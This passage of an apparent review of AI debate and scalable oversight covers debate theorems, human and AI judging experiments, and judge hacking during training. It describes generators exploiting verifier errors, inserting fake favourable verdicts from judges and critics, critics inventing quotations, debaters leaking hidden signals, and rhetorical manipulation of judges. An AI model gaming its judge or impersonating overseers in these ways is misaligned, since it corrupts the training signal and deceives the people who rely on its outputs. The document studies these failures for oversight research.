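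Stability also affects how much an honest prover earns. The theorem guarantees it an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, which is a very weak training signal. To avoid accepting false claims, the protocol rejects any claim that has no stable argument, even if the claim is true.

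The estimator's workload is another limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as comparable to the prover's, but their bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of them found and fixed the error.

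### How little the judge has to read

None of this work had measured how much of a debate the judge needs to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, introduced Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They consider a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. The claimant writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, so the total is at most

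log₂(number of gates) + 3.

The judge reads 13 bits for a circuit with 1,024 gates and about 23 for one with a million. More generally, if efficient debates can settle a problem, a judge can decide it by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

These bounds limit only how much the judge reads. They allow debaters unlimited computing power and transcripts of any length, so they don't solve the problem of flaws that neither debater can find. Counting bits can also underestimate human effort. A person can check a logic gate from three bits, but understanding one sentence of a contract may require definitions from many other pages.

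### Rewinding a single model

All of these protocols need one debater to argue for the truth. If the claimant gives a false answer and the challenger goes along with it, the judge never hears an objection. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by using only one model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. Restoring the state removes all trace of the earlier question, so the model can't adjust its answers to fit the verifier's other questions.

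This works for conclusions that would hold even if a small share of the judgements behind them were wrong. Suppose a model decides whether a company broke a law by combining 10,000 judgements about its records, and the decision would be the same even if 5% of those judgements were wrong. If the decision is false, then either the model combined the judgements incorrectly or more than 5% of them are wrong. An interactive proof checks how the model combined the judgements, and random samples check the judgements themselves. If more than 5% are wrong, 90 samples are enough for a 99% chance of catching a wrong one, as in Bodkin and colleagues' audits.

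Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on circuits that queried an image classifier up to 67 million times. The classifier stood in for the human judge, and the verifier typically queried it only about 76 times. The protocol saved the verifier time only on circuits with more than about seven million queries. On the largest, verification took an eighth as long as direct calculation. These figures exclude the one-time work of preparing each circuit.

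The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere the verifier doesn't rewind, such as an outside file. The method also can't check arguments in which every judgement matters. Doubly-efficient debate with uncertain judgements and prover-estimator debate have similar limits, which exclude some important work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce doubly-efficient debate with the example of drafting laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

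### Judges who make mistakes

Repeating a debate can correct for a judge's occasional random errors. If the honest debater wins 60% of the time, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time. But repetition doesn't help if every judge makes the same mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that the formal theory of debate treats human judgements as the definition of what is correct. If people consistently misjudge some kind of question, the wrong answer counts as right under the theory.

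Debate can make a judge's consistent mistake more damaging. Suppose the judge in the 1,024-step example always misreads one kind of step. A dishonest claimant can put its error in such a step, and an honest challenger will then lead the judge to it. A weakness that would affect 1% of ordinary checks could decide every debate in which a claimant can exploit it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions.

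Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They suggest choosing better judges, training them, or taking a majority vote. They expect debate to work once judges reach some threshold of skill, but they don't know whether people are above it.

People also make mistakes when they carry out checks. Zhang and colleagues study a case where a person questions a single model, rejects its claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it after enough checks pass. More checks catch more false claims but also wrongly reject more true ones. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time and a true claim passes 95% of the time. With five checks, the person would accept 3% of false claims and 77% of true ones. With ten, they would accept 0.1% of false claims and 60% of true ones.

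### Questions that don't break down

Debate works best on knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which Barnes and Christiano contrast with knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. An experienced doctor may recognize a disease at a glance and usually be right, but have no chain of reasoning that a patient could check. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Models that learn from large amounts of data probably have a lot of knowledge that comes from examples.

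Ideally, the debaters would then admit that they can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody could do better within the limits of the debate. If this reward is too easy to earn, debaters will plead ignorance about everything. Developers would notice that, but they might miss a confident answer from a debater that should have admitted ignorance.

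### Honest debaters with other aims

A debater can give the right answer and still use the debate to convey information the judge never asked for. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show how this could happen in doubly-efficient debate, where the claimant has to estimate probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. The claimant could report 75.1% instead of 75% as a signal and still win. Each change conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

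A debater could also choose which true facts to mention and in what order. If asked whether a program is safe, it might reach the right verdict using only evidence that makes a competitor's product look bad. The judge would learn the truth about the program but form a distorted view of the competitor.

Holland and colleagues propose that the challenger also look for small errors that persist over several rounds. This restricts the claimant more and gives the judge extra work, but it doesn't remove the problem. Their result is mathematical, so it shows that debate's rules permit this behaviour, not that trained models do it.

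### From equilibrium to trained models

Many hopes for debate concern its equilibrium, a state in which neither debater can do better by changing its strategy alone. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues study a game in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. They prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this game, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, for a chosen ε. Under the theorem's conditions, the prover benefits from being honest, which most ways of rewarding a model don't guarantee.

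The theorem's conditions are strict. With ε at 1%, ρ at 4 and arguments three levels deep, it guarantees that more than 95% of answers are right, but only if each debater is within about 0.00004 points of its best possible score, in a game whose last round alone is worth up to one point. The prover must also have a stable argument, and be able to answer every subclaim, on all but about four questions in 100,000.

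The theorem doesn't show that training will get this close. Irving and colleagues describe how training could go in circles. Once both debaters learn to be honest, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how to do it, so one of them can start lying again and win for a while. Developers can watch for some failures, because a prover's average score falls below a known threshold if it can't find stable arguments it can defend.

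Even at equilibrium, the guarantee holds only on average over the kind of questions used in training. It doesn't cover other kinds of questions, and the wrong answers it allows could all fall on the questions that matter most.

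## What debate experiments found with human and AI judges

The theorems about debate concern debaters who play almost perfectly. Researchers have also run debates between ordinary language models and counted how often the judge picks the right answer. To measure this, they need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. This is a limitation when the aim is to learn about systems that surpass everyone.

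### Stand-ins for a superior system

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a method, which researchers call sandwiching, for getting around this problem. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than a non-expert but cannot replace an expert. The non-expert works with the model to try to reach the right answer, and the expert's answer shows whether the non-expert succeeded. Bowman and colleagues used this method when they had people answer exam questions with the help of an unreliable assistant.

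Sandwiching requires someone who knows better than the model, so it doesn't cover cases where nobody does. It also relies on present-day systems, which may differ from future ones in important ways, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate experiments give the debaters an advantage over the judge in several ways, each with its own gap.

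| Stand-in | Why the debaters know more than the judge | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage | They have read a text that the judge can't see | The judge could understand the text, so the test doesn't cover reasoning beyond the judge's grasp |
| Weaker model as judge | A more capable model plays the debaters | A weak model's mistakes may not resemble a person's, and it may have seen the answers in training |
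| Lay person as judge | The debaters know a specialist subject | The questions usually test facts rather than long chains of reasoning |

### Debates about a hidden text

In most early experiments, judges answered reading-comprehension questions about long texts they couldn't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that these judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

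Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read everything. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried debate on mathematics, code and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem. Debate did little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), who review this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the early gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. When the judge can't see the text, one debater always has a reason to quote the lines that support the right answer, whereas a lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer does not.

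### People reading debates between copies of Claude

Carro and colleagues tested people on facts they were unlikely to know. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements about each of ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. One pair is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the true version, the government banned the flights and held back an existing market. In the false version, it paid for exploratory research and decided that supersonic travel wasn't viable. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words.

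Each participant picked a statement, read one debate and picked again. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned one copy of Claude that defended either the true statement or the false one. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept 507 responses across five experiments, so each result is based on a smaller group.

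| Condition | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |

In the main debate condition, 38 people picked the true statement before reading and 53 picked it afterwards. Nineteen switched to it and four switched away. After a consultancy, almost equal numbers switched each way, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

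Getting 53 answers right out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Participants started below 50% because many of them held false beliefs, and debate corrected some of those beliefs. Among people with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose wrongly. The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because the consultancy group started ten points higher and the nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

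People who were confident in their verdicts after a debate were right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled people who had judged alone with those who later joined a group discussion. In this pool, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of 85 or higher. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for another check, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

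### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater could win votes through style. In debates about four detective stories with known culprits, one model accused the culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and a human judge who hadn't read the story chose between them. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had a model regenerate one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a common bias in human judgement. That side might speak longer, use legal and technical jargon, rely on a fallacy such as a false dilemma, or keep returning to what the judge had learned first.

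The 369 participants judged one debate each and earned a bonus if they found the culprit. On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the sides were otherwise evenly matched, the side using it would win about 59% of the time. The researchers applied the techniques equally often to true and false accusations, so the manipulation helped whichever side used it. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each one to establish its effect separately.

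Liu and colleagues had screened these debates by having six AI models judge each one. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model had moved towards the manipulated side and none had moved away, and they regenerated any that failed. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already swayed an AI judge, and an average attempt might have less effect. But a model trained to win debates would also keep the techniques that work.

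The AI models in the screening varied a lot in how often they switched suspects. Each had 32 debates in which the manipulation favoured the suspect it had not originally picked. GPT-5.4 switched in 23 of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four.

The design also left out debate's main defence, the opponent's chance to reply. The researchers reused the opponent's speeches from the original, unmanipulated debate, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. Only one side used the techniques, whereas in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, verdicts improved when the debaters on both sides were more persuasive. Persuasion may therefore do less harm when both sides are good at it.

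Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting manipulation may protect people from it, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. Each story always used the same order, so differences between the stories could explain the gap instead.

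### AI judges on the science questions

Carro and colleagues showed their debates to eight AI models that score lower than Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. The five larger models already chose the true statement 85–93% of the time before reading a debate. Of these five, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with debate, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the other three models' accuracy changed little.

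The three small open models all got worse, though only Gemma-3-4B's decline, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. Much of the decline came from the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

To leave more room for improvement, the researchers also told the models what to believe about each general topic. Half of these beliefs were true and half were false, which brought initial accuracy close to 50% for the larger models. After the debates, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other three larger models showed no significant change on average, but the debates strengthened whichever belief GPT-5.2 had been given. Its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when the belief was true and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was false.

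People in the study held their own beliefs, but the models were instructed to answer from an assigned perspective and revise it if the debate provided strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may therefore have been playing its role well rather than judging badly. The results with no assigned belief avoid this problem but leave little room for improvement. Neither version closely matches a person who is sincerely mistaken.

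### Groups of judges

Several judges can outperform one if they make different mistakes. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining their answers. Debate raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 43.1% to 62.5%. When the researchers gave more weight to confident people, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result in the study. Individual members improved by about 13 percentage points and the groups by 19, so voting added to the effect of debate.

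These groups existed only in the analysis, and other groupings of the same answers might have produced somewhat different figures. When people did talk to each other, discussion did not improve accuracy. After a debate and 3–10 minutes in a chat room with other participants, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the debate with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the difference was not significant.

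The AI panels had three or seven members. Most consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some assigned a true belief and others a false one. Carro and colleagues report that debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any AI panel. With three judges, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting.

The study's design largely determined these scores. In half of the panels, most judges started with a false belief. After the debate, the majority vote was right in 12% of those panels and in 95% of the panels where most judges started with a true belief. The average could move far from 50% only if debate changed the minds of many judges who started with false beliefs, and it rarely did.

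Discussion lowered the accuracy of panels of three identical judges from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to agree. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Even when two of the three judges had a true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, because the third judge sometimes persuaded the others or prevented agreement. Failure to agree counted as a wrong answer.

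Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, raising their score from 58.3% to 64.3%, the only significant gain for AI panels at any stage. However, the same panels had scored 61.3% before the debate, so they finished only three points above where they started. The researchers had also given these judges different personal backgrounds in their prompts, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

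Weighting votes by confidence was also less promising with AI judges than with human judges. People were more often right when they felt sure, but the AI judges were surer of answers that matched their assigned belief, whether or not those answers were right.

### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues gave AI judges work that they could check for themselves. One model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a puzzle. A copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

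The programs were solutions to 976 competitive programming problems. The puzzles were the 120 problems in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge that approves everything can score well on plain accuracy. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with what share of the cases that call for that verdict receive it. In the baseline count, accepting everything gives a macro-F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.87 for the verifier.

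The last two columns below show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, according to a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict. Numbers ending in B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
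| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three changes, all of them gains, are significant. In those three successful pairings, false acceptances fell by 7–10 percentage points and false rejections stayed about the same. A critic could name an input on which the program failed, and the judge could trace the program on that input. Both puzzle judges could use a critic's objection even though they solved few of the puzzles alone (12.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 28.8% for Opus 4.5).

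The critic helped only where it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could when given only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Every debater model, including those in the unsuccessful pairings, was better at judging answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone did not make a critic helpful. The judge also had to examine the critic's claims, but gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped working through the problem once it had the critic's argument and summarized the critic's opinion instead.

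Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time, and their scores did not change significantly. A single critique therefore did about as well as a full debate and uses less computation. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, at least on code, because adding a second consultant that solved the problem independently and defended its own answer did not close the gap with debate.

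Part of the gain on code came from the original prompt, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example before giving a verdict. A simpler prompt raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely affected its score in debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so the gains on puzzles may also be too high.

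The critic helped a stronger judge less. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the same code transcripts, it scored 0.81 in consultancy and 0.84 in debate, a difference of 3.3 points.

In the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic itself, so a developer could have gotten similar results by using the critic's verdict without a judge. The judge matters if the critic might lie, but the critics in this experiment were free to give their own assessments. Later speeches may also matter more when the critic might lie, because the proposer needs a chance to answer a false objection.

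### Why AI judges gained in one experiment and not the other

Part of the explanation is the kind of claim the judge had to assess. A judge can follow the code to test a claim that a program fails on a certain input, but it can check a claim about American aviation policy in the 1970s only against its own memory. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the early results with hidden texts. The relevant facts were probably already in their AI judges' training data.

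The experiments also differed in how much choice the debaters had. Carro and colleagues assigned the positions, so the two debaters always disagreed and one always defended a falsehood. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose whether to object, so its choice was evidence about the answer.

Consultancy is also harder for debate to beat when the consultant chooses which answer to defend. A consultant with an assigned position argues for the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who trusts it will be wrong just as often. Elasky and colleagues' proposer instead defended an answer it had worked out itself.

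The gap in ability between judge and debaters probably matters, but the results conflict on how. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. Carro and colleagues tentatively explain their results the same way, with Claude Sonnet 4 too close in ability to Opus 4.5 and the small open models too far behind. But people were presumably further behind Opus 4.5 than most of the AI judges were, and people improved. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the debaters were copies of Opus 4.6, and the judge that gained the most was the previous version, Opus 4.5. General ability is a poor guide to the gap between those two models on this task, because Opus 4.6 solved more than twice as many of the puzzles as Opus 4.5. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to measure the critic and the judge on the intended task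 before relying on debate.

Some of the disagreement between results may be noise. When not assigned a belief, each of Carro and colleagues' larger models gave just under 200 verdicts, on 100 questions with the arguments in both orders. GPT-5.2's gain of 5.6 points was barely statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's loss of 6.3 points narrowly missed significance. The puzzle results are also imprecise, and the gain for Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from 6 to 26 points. The two null results on code are more precise and make a benefit of more than about five points unlikely.

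Elasky and colleagues' rule about when critics help is based on five pairings. In both pairings that failed, the critic had no advantage and the judge checked less, so the data can't separate the effects of these two conditions. Both puzzle pairings succeeded and used some of the most capable models in the experiment, so the type of task or general ability could also explain much of the pattern. A better test would be to predict the outcomes of new pairings before running the debates.

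## What happens when a system is trained against an AI verifier

The debaters in those experiments did not learn from the verdicts. A generator trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing better work, which is called judge hacking. This can happen even if the generator has nothing resembling an intention to deceive.

### How false acceptances become targets

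In a typical training loop, the generator writes several answers to the same question, and a judge that stays the same throughout training scores each one. The algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose that, in the baseline count, the verifier always misses the same 10 hidden faults, always catches the other 90, and rejects 5% of sound work at random. In each round of training, the generator learns to reproduce the mix of work that the verifier accepted in the previous round.

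| Rounds of training | Share of work accepted | Share of work that is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 3% |
| 50 | 95.6% | 13% |
| 88 | 97.5% | 50% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 96% |

The first round removes the faults that the verifier can detect, and the work improves. After that, work with hidden faults has a small advantage, because the verifier always accepts it but rejects one sound piece in 20. The advantage compounds until nearly all the work is faulty. Acceptance rises the whole time, so a developer can't tell from the reward alone when the work has started to get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern, in which training on a reward model's scores first helped and then hurt. Real training can do more damage than this example suggests, because it can also lead the generator to kinds of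 faults that it rarely produced before.

The telltale sign is a rising reward while accuracy, measured against ground truth, stays flat or falls. Researchers can also track how closely the verdicts match the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For the baseline count, it is

(855 × 90 − 10 × 45) / √(865 × 135 × 900 × 100) ≈ 0.75.

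The numerator of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) multiplies the counts of the two kinds of correct verdict, then subtracts the product of the counts of the two kinds of incorrect verdict. The denominator uses the totals for accepted, rejected, sound and faulty work. If a generator is hacking its judge, the MCC falls during training.

Human judges have the same weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) showed that training a model on human judgments can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct.

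### A wrong sum that looks right

Judge hacking can be hard to spot even in school arithmetic. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on word problems. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the reference answer, and its score depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

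The table shows results for six of the 12 generator-judge pairs, before training and after 150 steps, on problems Wang kept out of training.

| Generator | Judge | Accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| 0.5B | OLMo 7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |
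| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

In the second row, the judge ended up accepting 91% of answers when only 25% were right, so at least 66% of answers were wrong but accepted. None of the 12 pairings raised accuracy by more than four percentage points on average at any stage.

In one case, the strongest judge, Qwen 7B, accepted a wrong answer from the 1.5B generator. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The generator correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but it added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Most of the 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang examined were similarly fluent. Among the 220, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. The accepted wrong answers weren't padded, and in most pairings they were shorter than the wrong answers that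 the judge rejected.

Wang also trained both generators with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5B model improved by 5.4 points, so its lack of progress under the judge was the judge's fault. The 0.5B model showed no clear improvement even with true answers, so its flat results can't be blamed on the judge. But its accuracy stayed close to 33% with true answers, so its fall to 9% under the weakest Qwen judge is evidence against that judge.

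Accuracy during training was misleading. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the generator's sampled answers became more accurate at first. Wang checked four of these pairings and found that the generator had mostly become more consistent, giving its most likely answer more often. Under the Qwen 3B judge, the 1.5B model's sampled answers improved by 23 points, while its most likely answers improved by 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

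The models were small, and the judges had to answer without reasoning first. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the paper, and Wang checked the figures and read the sample answers, so the study is itself an example of assisted checking.

Letting the judge reason before scoring helps but does not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges on tasks without checkable answers. Generators trained against reasoning judges scored much better with a separate "gold-standard" judge, partly by learning to produce adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses AI judges. The gold-standard judge was also a model, so its high scores don't establish that the answers were good.

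### Training with a critic

Debate might prevent judge hacking by rewarding another model for exposing what the judge misses. Early attempts to train debaters instead measured the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models learned to debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't see. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that an AI judge in previous work had sided with a lone adviser about 90% of the time, so the researchers trained a better-calibrated one. Stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts with the new judge, but this leaves open whether debate training improves the generator's own answers.

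Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The generator was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The generator solved slightly fewer than the judge at first, but soon solved more.

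In the debate condition, the generator wrote a solution and a critic wrote a short critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solution, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both generator and critic and learned from both roles. The true answers served only to measure the results, except in a comparison run where they supplied the reward.

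| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic added 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7, or 45% of the gap. Its effect after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without ground truth wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. Accuracy declined as training continued with the judge alone, and the judge's MCC fell steadily, whereas adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak and the MCC held up for much longer.

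Without a critic, the generator used much cruder tricks than a wrong sum. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile over the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The generator assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, so it counted 128 orders, one for each possible set of leftovers from the first seven letters. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may bring it after she has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, which gives 704 in total. The judge accepted the generator's solution, which also contained invented favourable verdicts from the judge and from a critic that wasn't taking part, including "Very easy to follow. Correct.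 Easy win."

Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed. When training included a critic, the impersonation did not appear late in training.

Tricks like these also carry over to new problems. The gap between scores on training problems and scores on unseen problems was smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that exploits one weakness in a judge may work on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

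The two-point gain in peak accuracy is less certain than the difference in how well the judge resisted hacking. The true-answer figure comes from a single run, and the reported 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher was calculated as if repeated answers to the same problem were independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for writing solutions, so the generator changed more slowly. This may have delayed judge hacking regardless of what the critic wrote.

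A second experiment offers some further support for debate. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The generator hacked this judge faster than the normal one. A critique helped, and letting the generator reply to the critique helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it.

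Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to hide a mistake in every solution and persuade the judge that it was right. Training overrode this instruction, and peak accuracy was similar to before. This is a mild test, because overriding a prompt is probably easier than removing a goal a model acquired in earlier training.

### Critics that hack the judge

The critic is under the same pressure as the generator. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Right and wrong solutions then both score close to zero, so the generator has little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the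 players.

Even the short critiques were sometimes dishonest. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it for arguing successfully against them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It learned to point out skipped steps and quibble about the wording of problems. It also invented quotations when paired with the weakened judge.

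When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on true labels to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it learned only slowly, so the critic's own ability was not the main obstacle. Elasky and colleagues had found that a critic needs to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but in training that advantage is of limited use if the judge doesn't respond to the critic's evidence.

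Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because training often depends on how the answers to one question compare with each other. Suppose the judge gives a right solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4. If harsh critiques lower these scores to 0.3 and 0.1, the judge will reject both, but the right solution still scores higher, so training still favours it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, points out that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. False rejections of this kind weaken the signal, whereas false acceptances can reverse it by giving a wrong solution the higher score. A critic that hacks the judge may therefore do less harm than a generator that does,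 as long as the critiques don't erase the difference in scores between good and bad work.

### Whether the critic needs training

If training the critic causes problems, a developer might prefer to leave it as it is. Arcadia Alignment studied this option in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Instead of training models, the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then simulated a generator that picks the solution the judge scores highest, and a critic that picks the critique that lowers the score most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the arguments, and the main judge was a smaller Qwen model. The full procedure cost about $500 per question, so the main analysis covered only 28 questions.

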